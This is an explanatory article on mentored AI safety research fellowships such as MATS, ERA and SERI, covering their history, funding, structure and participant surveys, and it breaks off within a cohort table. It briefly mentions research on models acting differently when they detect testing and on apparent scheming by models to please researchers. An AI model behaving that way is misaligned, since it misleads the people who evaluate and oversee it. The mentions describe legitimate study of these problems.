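# Mentored research fellowships in AI safety

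## What is a mentored research fellowship?

A mentored research fellowship in AI safety is a paid, full-time programme, usually two to four months long, in which each participant, or fellow, carries out a research project under a named mentor. The mentor is an established researcher who proposes or approves the project and supervises it, usually on top of another job. Fellows start and finish together as a cohort, and most of them share an office. MATS, the largest programme, long called its fellows "scholars", and some of its mentors still do.

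AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems, especially the most capable ones, from causing serious harm, whether because the systems act against their developers' intentions or because people misuse them. Technical work includes interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do). Governance work covers the laws, standards and company policies on building and using AI.

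Five programmes have done most to shape the form:

- The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI Summer Fellowship* funds ten weeks of research by Stanford students on existential risks, meaning threats that could end human civilisation, of which AI is one.
- ERA, in Cambridge, England, grew out of the fellowship arm of CERI, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, and ERA (2024) narrowed its subject from all such risks to AI.
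- MATS, a non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London, has run since late 2021 and by mid-2026 counted 527 alumni.
- PIBBSS has since 2022 brought researchers from fields such as neuroscience, philosophy and evolutionary biology into AI safety for about three months at a time.
- The Anthropic Fellows Program, which the company behind the Claude models started in early 2025, has given more than 200 people projects under Anthropic's own researchers.

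Anthropic is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are others.

### The usual way into the field

Most people begin with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, one of the best known, is a free online course that takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. Participants read, write short responses and meet in groups of about eight for two-hour video discussions with a facilitator. They need a rough understanding of how developers train language models, and BlueDot offers a two-hour primer to anyone without it. Participants don't have to produce research to finish the course.

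Some people then take an intermediate step. In BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project*, a participant spends 25 hours on a small piece of work, with a weekly check-in. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is four or five weeks of full-time machine-learning engineering in London. It is for people who already code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability.

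The fellowship requires much more than either. A fellow works full time (40 hours a week at MATS), often moves to another city or country, and takes on a question nobody has answered yet. Within about three months, the fellow has to turn a vague interest into something testable, get a result, and explain it to people who know the subject.

After the fellowship, some fellows go straight into jobs at frontier labs, non-profits or government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd said that such employers need new hires who are good enough to justify the time it takes to manage them, and who can preferably manage other people before long. Other fellows start a doctorate, which means committing to one subject for years. An independent grant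 lets a researcher work without an employer, but the researcher has to persuade a funder with a plan and then carry it out with little supervision. One such funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which is also the largest backer of the fellowships. A few fellows start organisations, which adds fundraising and hiring to their research.

Many people skip steps or repeat them. According to Kidd, about 15% of MATS fellows already have a doctorate when they arrive, and about 20% have no bachelor's degree. PIBBSS is mainly for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, who already have research experience and are changing fields. Some ARENA alumni have gone on to MATS or to one of two London fellowships, LASR Labs and Pivotal.

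### One fellow, from application to poster

Tomasz is a fictional software developer in Kraków. He is 27, the median age of a MATS fellow, and he has done the BlueDot course and one small project at weekends. The dates and terms below are those of MATS's summer 2026 cohort unless another cohort is named.

In January Tomasz fills in the general application, which MATS (2026) expected to take one to two hours. He passes the first cut and applies to several streams. A stream is one mentor, or a team of mentors, together with the fellows they supervise. Each stream has its own research agenda, so he is approaching several possible supervisors at once, much as an applicant for a doctorate would. One stream requires a coding test, and another requires a short research task and an interview. MATS also contacts his references. In late March he gets an offer that names his likely mentor.

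He moves to Berkeley in June. MATS covers his housing, meals and travel, and he receives a stipend, a fixed living allowance in place of a salary, which MATS set at $15,000 for the twelve weeks. The difference from a salary is a real one: MATS does not employ its fellows, and Kidd said that their money comes as a grant from a third party. (The sums change from cohort to cohort. For the one that starts in January 2027, MATS (2026) announced $6,400 a month.)

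Tomasz also has a compute budget of $12,000 to rent processors for his experiments and pay for access to companies' models. He has to explain what an experiment needs and why before he can spend any of it. According to Kidd, most fellows use far less than the full amount.

Tomasz's mentor works at a frontier lab and gives him an hour a week, plus replies to messages in between. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows should expect at least an hour, and some mentors give two or three. Tomasz arrives with a broad interest in whether language models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Over the first two weeks, he and his mentor narrow this to one experiment on three openly available models.

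For the other 39 hours, Tomasz is on his own or with the fellows at the next desks. Every week he also sees his research manager, a member of the programme's staff who helps fellows with planning, progress and obstacles so that mentors can spend their time on the research. When his first experiment shows nothing, he spends eight days tidying his code before admitting it to anyone. The research manager gets him to take the null result to his mentor and ask what to try next.

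Around the midpoint, the fellow submits a research plan. At the end of August, he presents a poster at the closing symposium and answers questions from researchers who work on the same problems.

By then Tomasz has a result but no paper, so he applies for an extension, which at MATS means six to twelve more funded months. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan and the poster, in which reviewers and fellows do not know each other's identities. About three quarters of fellows continue. MATS estimates that extensions make up roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend there, so "a three-month fellowship" is a slightly misleading description of what most of them do. Tomasz stays for six months, finishes the paper with two co-authors, and starts applying for jobs with a mentor who will vouch for him.

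The other programmes have much in common with MATS. Pivotal (2026) offers a weekly meeting with a mentor and weekly help from a research manager over nine weeks in London, and ERA provides a mentor and research management over ten weeks in Cambridge.

### Courses, bootcamps, internships and doctorates

The table compares the fellowship with similar programmes, in order of length. Internships and doctorates vary by company and country, so those rows give only the usual pattern.

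| | Length | Pay | Supervision | Who chooses the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading group or course | About five hours a week for six to eight weeks | None | A facilitator leads the discussion | No new question; participants study existing work |
| Coding bootcamp | Four to five weeks, full time | No stipend, though ARENA covers travel, housing and food | Teaching assistants | The organisers, until a one-week final project |
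| Company internship | About three months | A wage | A manager in the company | The company |
| Mentored fellowship | Two to four months, then an extension for some | A stipend | A mentor, often with a research manager | Mentor and fellow, in varying shares |
| Doctorate | Three to six years | A stipend, usually modest | One or more academic supervisors | The student, increasingly, within the supervisor's field |

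Fellowships differ from reading groups and doctorates in commitment and credentials, as well as in length and pay. Reading groups demand so little that many people drop out. AI Safety Collab (2025), which supports local groups through an eight-week course, reported a completion rate of 63% for its earlier rounds. A doctorate ends in a degree that any university will recognise, whereas MATS, according to Kidd, confers no formal accreditation. Some doctoral programmes also train students in cohorts. One on symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules), listed on the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board*, has a group of students train together while each does original research.

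Fellowships differ in who chooses the research project. In the research track of the summer fellowship at GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, participants pursue a project of their own choice, according to *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. Practice varies just as much within MATS. In a stream on cybersecurity tests, mentors assign the direction and fellows choose the tactics. At the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that takes MATS fellows, mentor and fellow choose a project together, but it must suit the centre's research goals. A biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude but keeps a veto. In the MATS stream that Anthropic's researchers run, mentors pitch projects at the start, fellows may pitch too, and everyone gets about a week to try things out before stating a preference.

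A typical fellow has less control over the research question than a doctoral student has by the end of a thesis, but more than an intern has.

The Anthropic Fellows Program comes closest to an internship. Fellows spend four months working under Anthropic staff on questions that match the company's research priorities, and Anthropic gave the stipend for its 2026 cohorts as $3,850 a week. An ordinary intern would expect to work inside the company's own systems, on things it may never publish, but fellows mostly use outside tools, such as open-source models and publicly available interfaces, and aim to produce a public paper. Like an internship, the programme often leads to a job. Anthropic reported this year that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined the company. This percentage is a conversion rate, the share of fellows later hired by the organisation that ran or hosted their programme.

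A programme's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a mentored research fellowship. The *Better Futures Fellowship* is actually a remote discussion course of about five hours a week with a short project at the end, and BlueDot lists ARENA, a bootcamp, among the fellowships its alumni enter. Some mentored research fellowships are called internships. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Summer Research Internship* (2021) was a ten-week mentored programme of the kind described here, and ERA still called its own programme a research internship in 2024.

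### Two accounts of what a fellowship does

On the first account, a fellowship trains people. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that hiring managers tell MATS they have money and vacancies but applicants fall short of their bar, and that MATS exists to get people up to it. By doing research next to someone who does it well, a fellow learns which questions are worth three months, when to give up on an experiment, and how to write up a result so that others believe it. The training effect is the change in a fellow's ability or career that the programme causes.

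On the second account, a fellowship has a screening effect. Selection and observation identify people who were already able, so employers don't have to guess. Kidd described this too, calling it credibility. A former fellow has passed a demanding selection process and has a reference from a senior researcher and finished work to show. Fellows can also learn about themselves this way. CERI's *AI Safety Overview* invited applicants to treat its 2022 fellowship as a test of whether research suited them.

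The programmes claim both to train people and to screen them. MATS describes its aim as to "find and train" talented people, and ERA (2025) as to "identify and support" aspiring researchers. The training and screening accounts differ over the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same person without the fellowship. This can't be observed directly, so the closest substitute is to compare someone who narrowly got a place with a close reject, an applicant who narrowly missed one. If fellowships mainly train, Tomasz should be a better researcher than the close reject a year later. If they mainly screen, the two should be about equally good, but Tomasz should be easier for an employer to spot.

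## How did the Stanford and Cambridge summer programmes begin the model?

The arrangement Tomasz joined took shape between 2020 and 2022, and students at Stanford and Cambridge did much of the work. They built on an existing practice, since a few research groups already took on juniors for the summer.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at the University of California, Berkeley, was one of these groups. According to CHAI's *Summer 2020 Interns* (2020), its members mentored eight interns that year, all online. One was a Berkeley undergraduate who worked on interpreting reward models, the parts of a training system that score an AI's behaviour. CHAI could take only as many interns as its own researchers had time to supervise.

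The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford came closer to the later model. In 2020 FHI received about 300 applications, interviewed about 50 people and took 27 fellows, from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, for a six-week online programme. By default each fellow had a mentor and a project, and some mentors came from other organisations, including OpenAI. FHI expected the work to result in a research article or something similar, according to its *Summer Research Fellowship*. FHI decided not to run the programme in 2021.

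### Stanford: find your own mentor

The Stanford programme grew out of an undergraduate course. Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist, and Paul Edwards, who had worked on climate change and the role of computers in nuclear war, first taught "Preventing Human Extinction" in 2019. Luby told The Stanford Daily that he was surprised by how many students wanted to take it (*Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats*, 2020). Open Philanthropy contacted him, and they discussed how to help students who took such risks seriously. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) opened in May 2020, led by Luby and Edwards. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, president of the university's effective altruism group, helped to design its summer programme.

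That first summer, Open Philanthropy's money was to pay for 10 to 20 undergraduate projects at $7,500 each. Jeyapragasan told The Stanford Daily that scores of detailed applications came in, most of them on climate change, and SERI could not afford to fund them all. Applicants had to submit a project proposal and find a mentor themselves, which favoured students who already knew a researcher willing to supervise them. MATS would later name the lack of such contacts as one of the main barriers to entering the field.

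In 2021 SERI ran the programme online and opened it to applicants from anywhere in the world. FHI's own fellowship in Oxford was closed, so FHI staff offered to help run Stanford's. SERI (2021) advertised it as one of very few openings that summer for junior researchers interested in existential risk.

Open Philanthropy provided $210,000 for the fellows' stipends, enough for 28 people at the 2020 rate. It paid the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that supports university research groups, instead of paying Stanford directly. Sources differ on the date of the grant. *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2021), published by Good Ventures, the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy mostly directed, gives May 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a third party's copy of the grant list, gives March. Neither source explains the difference, but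 funders often record one date for a decision and another for a payment, which may account for it.

For 2022, SERI (2022) moved the fellowship to Berkeley as a ten-week, in-person programme. It offered places for research on AI, biosecurity, nuclear risk and climate change, and kept a remote option for international applicants because it couldn't help them get visas. An assistant organiser from Trinity College Dublin described a Berkeley summer of this kind, with about 30 fellows, in Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Enabling Research in X-Risk*. The organisers furnished an office floor so that fellows from different subjects would run into each other, and flew the remote fellows in for a three-day retreat so that they would feel part of the same community.

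The fellowship has since returned to roughly its original form. For summer 2026, Stanford University (2026) accepted only its own students and required them to be on campus. It offered $8,000, $500 more than in 2020, and still listed AI as one of four example risks, alongside nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage. Under SERI's one lasting change, fellows now get weekly advice from a mentor as part of the programme and finish with a poster and a presentation.

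### Cambridge: a place first, then a mentor

Nandini Shiralkar founded the Cambridge programme in 2021 while studying engineering at the university, according to ERA, the organisation it became. CERI, a network of students and academics, ran it at first.

The 2022 round is the best documented of the early ones. Applicants answered essay questions and had a short interview, and CERI (2022) hoped to accept 20 to 30. Each would get £5,600 for ten weeks, plus a room in a Cambridge college, food, travel and a desk in a shared office. The stipend, worth about $7,400, nearly matched Stanford's. Unlike Stanford, CERI chose people first, and its staff then helped them develop a project and paired each of them with a suitable mentor. That meant more work for the organisers, but an undergraduate no longer needed to know anybody in the field to apply.

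The Cambridge fellowship needed money for rooms and staff as well as stipends. According to the EA Forum's *Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative*, CERI had received nearly $750,000 from Open Philanthropy for the fellowship by July 2022.

The projects varied widely. CERI (2022) records that at the closing symposium one fellow presented work on why neural networks sometimes generalise in surprising ways, and another on how West African countries could detect disease outbreaks sooner. Others had studied nuclear deterrence, or whether a "super pest" could damage the world's food supply. Mentors came from many institutions, including the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER's *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022) describes a project by two fellows, Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney, on whether the existing guidance for companies that make DNA to order was good enough at screening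 orders to stop someone from recreating a dangerous pathogen.

CERI said it cared less about the fellows' findings than about training them for more useful careers. Its success was hard to judge after a single summer, since most of the benefit was supposed to come years later. CERI didn't immediately commit to a 2023 round, saying it was first evaluating its impact and reconsidering its strategy.

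### MATS: one mentor and five students

MATS began in autumn 2021 as a second, much narrower project within SERI. The name stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", where ML is machine learning and alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

In December 2021 SERI reported that it had spent six weeks on a "work trial" with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who did all the mentoring himself. Hubinger picked earlier research posts, and each participant chose one to explain and extend in writing. The exercise took little effort to set and would have shown him fairly quickly who understood the material.

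Ryan Kidd was one of the participants. He told Haimes, who hosts the podcast Into AI Safety, that the pilot "ended up being five different individuals", all from the first AI safety course run by EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group. The course later became BlueDot Impact. The participants spent six weeks in a part-time online reading group and then two months on research projects. SERI had expected 10 to 15 posts from the trial, so it probably started with more people than the five who stayed for the projects. The course gave MATS people who already knew the basic arguments. Luby and Edwards and CERI couldn't count on that when they took in students of every subject.

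Kidd named Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop as the co-founders. Kidd had just finished a doctorate in physics in Australia, where he had run a university effective altruism group for several years. During the pilot he visited Berkeley and gave the organisers several recommendations, and they invited him to help run the next round. Zhang then left to help start the Center for AI Safety with the researcher Dan Hendrycks. Warlop stayed for a while, and Christian Smith joined as Kidd's co-director. Kidd gives a shorter account in *Ryan Kidd on AI safety fieldbuilding*, a talk to a Japanese AI safety network, where he says that he joined the leadership team and the old team left. Later in that event his host credited him with founding MATS in 2022, which is wrong for the pilot but reasonable for the much larger programme that followed.

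The second round, in summer 2022, was the first at full scale, with 31 fellows and 7 mentors according to MATS. Its organisers explained their thinking at unusual length. SERI (2022) argued that the scarcest resource was mentors' time, and that one-to-one work with a mentor was the quickest way to learn alignment research, better for many people than reading alone. Several rules followed from this:

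- Each mentor wrote the selection questions for their own applicants.
- The organisers would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one.
- A two-week trial came before the main eight weeks in Berkeley.
- Mentors could leave at any time.
- For the first few months, the organisers generally preferred fellows to work on the mentor's research agenda and not their own.

The Stanford and Cambridge fellowships started with the student's idea and then looked for someone to supervise it, whereas MATS started with the mentor. The MATS approach probably made it easier to recruit busy researchers, who could expect some useful help in return, but it gave fellows less freedom than those in Cambridge had.

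SERI also said that many people could become alignment researchers but were often held back by mundane obstacles, such as knowing no possible mentors, having no peers to talk to, or being unable to afford the risk. If that was right, selection and mentoring served different purposes, and the programme helped by removing obstacles for people who already had the talent. This differs somewhat from both the training and screening accounts, since someone held back by rent money needs no new skills and may not need an employer's attention either.

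MATS grew quickly. Hubinger had been the only mentor in late 2021, and by October 2022 SERI (2022) listed 17 for the third round. Open Philanthropy's grants grew with it:

| Round | Grants | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2021–22 | $195,000 | BERI |
| Summer 2022 | $1,008,127 | BERI |
| Winter 2022–23 | $1,538,000 | AI Safety Support, another non-profit |

The figures come from three grant announcements, for the pilot, the second round and the third. Money was easy to find in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was funding many AI safety projects through its charitable fund. FTX collapsed that November. Kidd told Haimes that MATS never took FTX money and was one of few projects of its kind from that summer to survive. He credited proper policies on staff and community welfare and, more importantly, an early effort to work out how Open Philanthropy made its funding decisions and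 then do the same thing better.

MATS seems to have separated from Stanford gradually. None of the grants in the table went to the university, and the main programme was in Berkeley. Job advertisements still used the name "SERI MATS" in June 2023. By its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 programme, which had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, MATS (2024) had dropped "SERI" and was calling itself the "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program". The most likely reason for the change is that few ties to Stanford remained. Zhang had left, Kidd and Smith were running the programme, and Stanford had its own, different fellowship for students of any existential risk.

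### Why Cambridge chose AI

In 2023 the Cambridge fellowship became the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), under the legal and financial umbrella of the think tank Rethink Priorities. It shortened the programme to eight weeks and replaced the stipend with a salary at a rate of £31,200 a year, or about £4,800 for the summer (ERA, 2023). Fellows could still work on any existential risk, though the fellowship later changed its subject.

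ERA's retrospective on that summer suggests that the mixture worked well. Fellows heard about unfamiliar risks from people with quite different views, and ERA concluded from its survey that this was a key contributor to an atmosphere of "truth-seeking". Many fellows rated the other fellows' company among the most important parts of the programme.

When ERA narrowed its subject to AI the next year, its announcement gave one reason, that it wanted to direct its resources towards "an increasingly capable emerging technology". It referred people interested in other risks to a fellowship at the University of Chicago. Open Philanthropy's descriptions of its grants changed too. *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship*, on the 2023 grant, describes a programme on existential risks in general, and *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship*, on the 2024 grant, describes one on advanced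 AI. The change could reflect pressure from the funder, or Open Philanthropy could have been describing what ERA had already decided. ERA now covers biosecurity again, including where it overlaps with AI.

When two of ERA's former research managers publicly questioned the decision, ERA explained it more fully. It said that Cambridge had exceptional AI researchers who could serve as mentors, and that the fellows who had worked on AI had done especially well since. Four of the six former fellows whose careers ERA had recently profiled had worked on AI.

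The second argument is weak. ERA itself had warned that the six were not a representative sample. One critic, who had managed the AI governance fellows, pointed out that there had been more of them than other fellows, and that they had been older and more experienced on average. AI jobs were also opening up faster than jobs in nuclear or climate risk, so AI fellows would have found work more easily even if the fellowship had taught everyone equally well. The other critic had managed the climate fellows, of whom there had been only seven, most of them too recent to judge. He added that in one of the non-AI subjects, three quarters of the 2022 fellows had since moved into AI work or been offered AI doctorates.

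He still thought, without much confidence, that the switch was right on balance, because AI had far more openings for junior people. But he recognised that if jobs in AI safety were that plentiful, many of ERA's AI fellows might have got them without ERA. He knew of a few rejected applicants who had done something like that.

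## What happens during a MATS fellowship?

The programme Tomasz joined in 2026 had changed a lot since 2022, often because fellows or mentors disliked some part of it. Two long reviews by MATS staff record many of the complaints. Rocket, Gil and colleagues reviewed summer 2023, when 60 fellows worked with 15 mentors, and MATS reviewed the following winter. The high ratings should be treated with some caution, because MATS surveyed its own participants and most of the winter fellows also applied to MATS for an extension. The criticisms are easier to trust, because the organisers had no motive to exaggerate them.

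### Preparation, which most streams gave up

In summer 2023 the fellowship began with four weeks of remote training. MATS admitted 69 people to this phase and enrolled them in Alignment 201, a discussion course that follows on from the usual introduction to the field. The course was meant to give everyone enough breadth to understand each other's research and the visiting speakers. About a quarter of the group attended none of the four sessions, and only about 15% attended all of them. Many mentors had set their own reading, and some had told their fellows to give the course low priority. Those who rated the course gave it an average of 6.8 out of 10.

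MATS dropped the course that winter and instead held seven weekly discussions in Berkeley, on questions such as how hard alignment is and which government measures would reduce the risk from AI. Fellows were expected to come unless they opted out. The median fellow went to four, and more than half of fellows wanted fewer discussions. One said that finding half a day for the reading and the discussion became much harder as deadlines approached. MATS decided to make the discussions opt-in and to hold more of them in the early weeks. Both the course and the discussions seem to have failed because they competed for time that fellows owed to their mentors' projects.

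Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and one of MATS's longest-serving mentors, kept the preparatory phase for his own stream, where it also serves as a selection round. In late 2023 he took 30 people for five weeks online. For three weeks they watched him do research live, read papers together and wrote code in pairs. Each pair then spent two weeks on a small research project, and Nanda chose ten people to go to Berkeley, mainly based on those projects. They continued the same work there.

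Jay Bailey, whom Nanda turned down in an earlier round, said the process still helped him decide whether to pursue interpretability long term. The phase has barely changed since. For summer 2026, it ran for five weeks in February and March with about 32 people, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice on an academic mailing list.

### The weeks in Berkeley

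The main phase lasted eight weeks in summer 2023 and ten weeks the following winter. Fifty of the summer fellows came in person and ten worked remotely. Their office was next to Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety researchers, so mentors and speakers based there could easily drop in.

For the winter, MATS moved everything to Lighthaven, a renovated inn where many fellows both lived and worked. The staff worried that people would overwork, but when asked, 44 fellows said the balance was right, eight said they had worked too much and four said too little. Mentors complained that there weren't enough meeting rooms, and one had to meet his fellows on a couch in a public area.

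How fellows spent their time depended mostly on their mentor. In the summer survey, about a quarter of fellows said they had complete control over their research direction, another quarter had picked from a list or received an assignment, and the rest fell in between. Roughly half said their mentor discussed the project only in outline, and the other half said their mentor discussed how to carry it out in detail. In the winter cohort, mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with each fellow.

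Some pairings went badly. One winter fellow realised too late that a mentor wanted someone who would write code and not ask about the bigger picture. MATS had already tried to prevent such mismatches by having each mentor publish a statement of how they worked, so that applicants could avoid a style that didn't suit them.

Fellows in the Anthropic researchers' stream see the projects before committing to one. By summer 2026 the stream's opening session had become a joint event where, according to MATS, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitched projects. One primary mentor then makes the main decisions on each project, even if others help to supervise.

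### The research plan

Halfway through, every fellow must submit a research plan. In the 2023 cohorts it had three parts: the danger that motivated the research, how the research would reduce that danger (the "theory of change"), and a concrete plan of work. MATS wanted fellows to practise thinking about why a project mattered as well as how to do it. It also intended the plans to help it judge extension applications and to give fellows a basis for grant proposals.

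In summer 2023 a staff member and seven former fellows marked the plans, which averaged 74 out of 100. Fellows lost the most marks on the danger and the theory of change, and did better on the plan of work. Several didn't try very hard because they didn't want an extension or already had funding for one, and some mentors told them to get on with their research instead.

For the winter, MATS modelled the plan on the application form of the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker that paid for many extensions. At the start, 69% of fellows felt unconfident about writing a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. MATS attributed much of this gain to the new plan, but the summer cohort had gone from 70% unconfident to 80% confident with the old one, so the redesign can't have made much difference to confidence. Better evidence for the new plan is that 30 of the 42 winter fellows who applied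 to the fund got a grant.

### Fewer seminars

MATS held 23 guest seminars during its eight-week programme in summer 2023, along with nine workshops and regular social events. Attendance at the seminars was low. There were also so many announcements that at least once a sizeable fraction of the fellows didn't know about an imminent deadline. The next winter, MATS held 12 guest seminars over a longer programme.

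Fellows rated in-person seminars 0.9 points higher than remote ones on a ten-point scale. Rocket and colleagues interpreted this result cautiously because the in-person speakers were those who happened to live nearby. Talks by fellows did well even compared with those by experienced researchers, and MATS encouraged fellows to give more.

Networking events worked best when fellows didn't outnumber the people they had come to meet. The winter cohort disliked a lunch at FAR Labs, another shared office, because fellows outnumbered the others there. A dinner with Constellation's researchers scored about a point higher than it had in the summer, which MATS attributed to holding it at Constellation's office rather than MATS's. Over the winter programme, the median fellow gained five professionals they would feel comfortable asking for advice, though remote fellows gained fewer.

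### From scholar support to research management

In summer 2023 MATS employed five coaches under the name Scholar Support. Fellows could meet with a coach about their project, productivity or career, and coaches did not tell mentors what was said. MATS set this up because many mentors could spare only an hour or two a week, which went on technical questions, and because mentors helped decide who got an extension, which gave fellows a reason to hide problems from them. Tomasz, who spent eight days tidying code, might have told a coach about it before he told his mentor.

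Of the 60 fellows, 49 booked at least one coaching meeting, but ten people used half of the coaching hours. MATS asked users how large a grant they would have accepted instead of the coaching. The mean answer was $3,705 and the median was $750. The median is the better guide because one fellow answered $40,000 and confirmed that it wasn't a typo.

Confidentiality turned out to cause problems. A coach who knew that a fellow was stuck couldn't tell the mentor, and didn't hear when the mentor's priorities changed. If two fellows in the same stream had different coaches, nobody noticed when they had the same problem.

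In the autumn of 2023, a MATS coordinator in London tried holding compulsory weekly meetings with each fellow mentored by Ethan Perez. The coordinator asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power the fellow needed and whether they had any feedback for Perez. Perez got a written summary every week, and said the notes were adding "almost all of the value" of his own one-to-one meetings.

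MATS adopted this model, called research management, for most streams that winter. The managers passed information to mentors with the fellow's consent. Of the 56 fellows who answered the final survey, 92% had met their manager at least once. The table compares their answers with those of the summer fellows who had used Scholar Support.

| | Scholar Support, summer 2023 | Research management, winter 2023–24 |
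|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of recommending it | 7.9 out of 10 | 7.9 out of 10 |
| Median value, as an equivalent grant | $750 | $1,000 |
| Median productive hours gained | 8 | 10 |

The winter programme was also two weeks longer, so fellows seem to have got about as much from the new model as from the old one. Mentors gained more clearly, as they had received nothing directly from Scholar Support. They put a median value of $3,000 on research management, and every mentor who answered wanted to keep working with a research manager. Only about 15 answered the question about value, judging by MATS's totals. One mentor replaced group meetings with individual ones after a manager reported that the fellows would prefer it.

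Fellows lost some privacy in exchange. One mentor liked having a second source in case there was something the fellow "doesn't say directly to me", the kind of disclosure the old rule was meant to prevent. MATS still kept the community manager, who helps with conflicts, illness and distress, separate from anyone who evaluates fellows.

The mentors' main criticism of research managers was that they knew too little about research, and 40% of mentors who had a research manager said that more research experience would help. MATS planned to hire three or four more managers for summer 2024 and to give research experience more weight. According to MATS, research managers now meet most fellows and mentors every week.

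### The closing symposium

In summer 2023, each project got a ten-minute talk at a one-day symposium, with two sessions running at once. The winter symposium was spread over two days so that talks didn't overlap. The audience, which included the other fellows, scored each talk on its content, motivation and style. The average score was 86 out of 100 both times, which probably reflects the friendliness of the audiences more than the quality of the research.

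By summer 2025, with a cohort of 100, MATS was holding a one-day event with ten spotlight talks and a poster session for everyone else's work, rather than two days of talks, which would be a lot to sit through. MATS chose the ten teams based on their research plans, which gave fellows who didn't care about the extension a reason to take the plan seriously.

The symposium also shows which subjects a cohort worked on. In winter 2023–24, the whole first day was on interpretability. Some form of interpretability featured in 52% of the talks, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the exact computations inside a model, featured in 37%. MATS thought the mechanistic branch was over-represented and planned to take on more people in evaluations and in the oversight and control of AI systems. At the symposium of 28 March 2026, according to a MATS newsletter, 17 of the 54 posters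 were on interpretability, 13 on oversight and control, and eight on governance and strategy. One team argued that some apparent scheming by models might be an attempt to please the researchers. Another checked how far AI companies complied with the EU's code of practice.

### What fellows valued most

On average, fellows rated their likelihood of recommending the programme to a friend or colleague at 8.9 out of 10 in the summer and 9.2 in the winter. They rated their mentors at 8.0 and 8.1, respectively.

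Fellows disagreed about where the value of the programme came from. In the summer, 61% said that at least half of it came from their mentor, but answers ranged from 10% to more than 90%. In the winter, 38% called mentorship the most valuable part, and half of the others chose their fellow participants. Rocket and colleagues found that people who would otherwise have spent the summer at an alignment organisation attributed more of the value to their mentors. They thought this was probably because such people already had contacts in the field, whereas newcomers had more to gain from the people around them. The median winter fellow thought the office had contributed a significant part of the value, and seminars, workshops and strategy discussions only a small part.

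The winter figures come from a final survey that 56 of the 63 fellows completed. Rocket and colleagues gave no overall response rate for the summer. Only 17 people answered an optional question about how useful the summer would have been without MATS. Nine said "somewhat less" useful and eight said "much less".

Fellows also thought they had improved. On ten-point scales, the winter cohort's ratings of their own technical skill rose by 1.5 points on average, and their ratings of their knowledge of the field rose by 1.9. Mentors tended to rate fellows higher than the fellows rated themselves. There was no comparison group, and the mentors had picked the people they were judging. Even so, they thought only 23 of the 56 fellows they assessed could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team within a year.

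### The extension

At the end of the winter programme, the obstacle to a career in AI safety that fellows named most often was their publication record, which more than 60% cited. Ten weeks was long enough to get a project going but seldom long enough to finish a paper, and almost all the fellows who stayed on did so to finish their projects.

The best account of this stage is MATS's review of the extension that followed, from April to July 2024. Fifty fellows applied and 36 got a place. MATS considered the mentor's endorsement, the marks for the research plan and whether the fellow had found outside funding. It treated an outside grant as a second opinion on the research, but this made a fellow's chances depend partly on how much money a few funders had that season. MATS now offers funding with the extension, and the criteria that Tomasz met in 2026 did not include an outside grant.

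About 45% of the group worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) shared office, 11% worked at FAR Labs in Berkeley, and the rest worked remotely. Visas were one reason for choosing London, because foreign researchers could do independent research there for up to six months, whereas visits to the United States were usually limited to three.

Only 16 people, most of them based in London, answered the survey at the end, and 18 took part in a follow-up about five months later. About 75% had published something, whether a paper, a blog post or code. MATS is inconsistent about conference papers, saying in one place that a conference accepted the work of 57% of those who published, and in another that 57% of the whole group had a peer-reviewed paper. If the first version is right, about 43% of the whole group had a paper accepted. Fellows were evenly split on whether they had done less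 than they hoped, about as much, or more.

Many fellows said they had produced work they could show to others during the extension. Sara Price, a fellow, called it "the most valuable part of MATS" because it left more time to explore and to work with people from other streams. The drawback of the freedom was isolation, especially for remote fellows. Mentors were around less, so research managers mattered more, but some junior fellows had little experience of working with a manager and weren't sure how to make use of one. In one case, new fellows were extending a former fellow's project without having met that person, and an introduction could have saved them several weeks.

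Three of the 18 people in the follow-up had no job or other paid position. MATS called this a partial failure of its process for helping people leave, and proposed regular career coaching with a backup plan for each fellow. It also considered optional deadlines timed to conference submissions and more regular contact across the cohort.

Since then the extension has grown from four months to between six and twelve. When MATS opened applications for autumn 2026, it wrote that over 80% of fellows receive an extension. In its winter 2027 announcement, it wrote that over 80% of those who apply receive one, a weaker claim that fits its programme pages better.

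### Three cohorts a year and two new tracks

MATS numbers its cohorts, and the table gives the sizes it has published since the summer 2023 review.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS 4.0, summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
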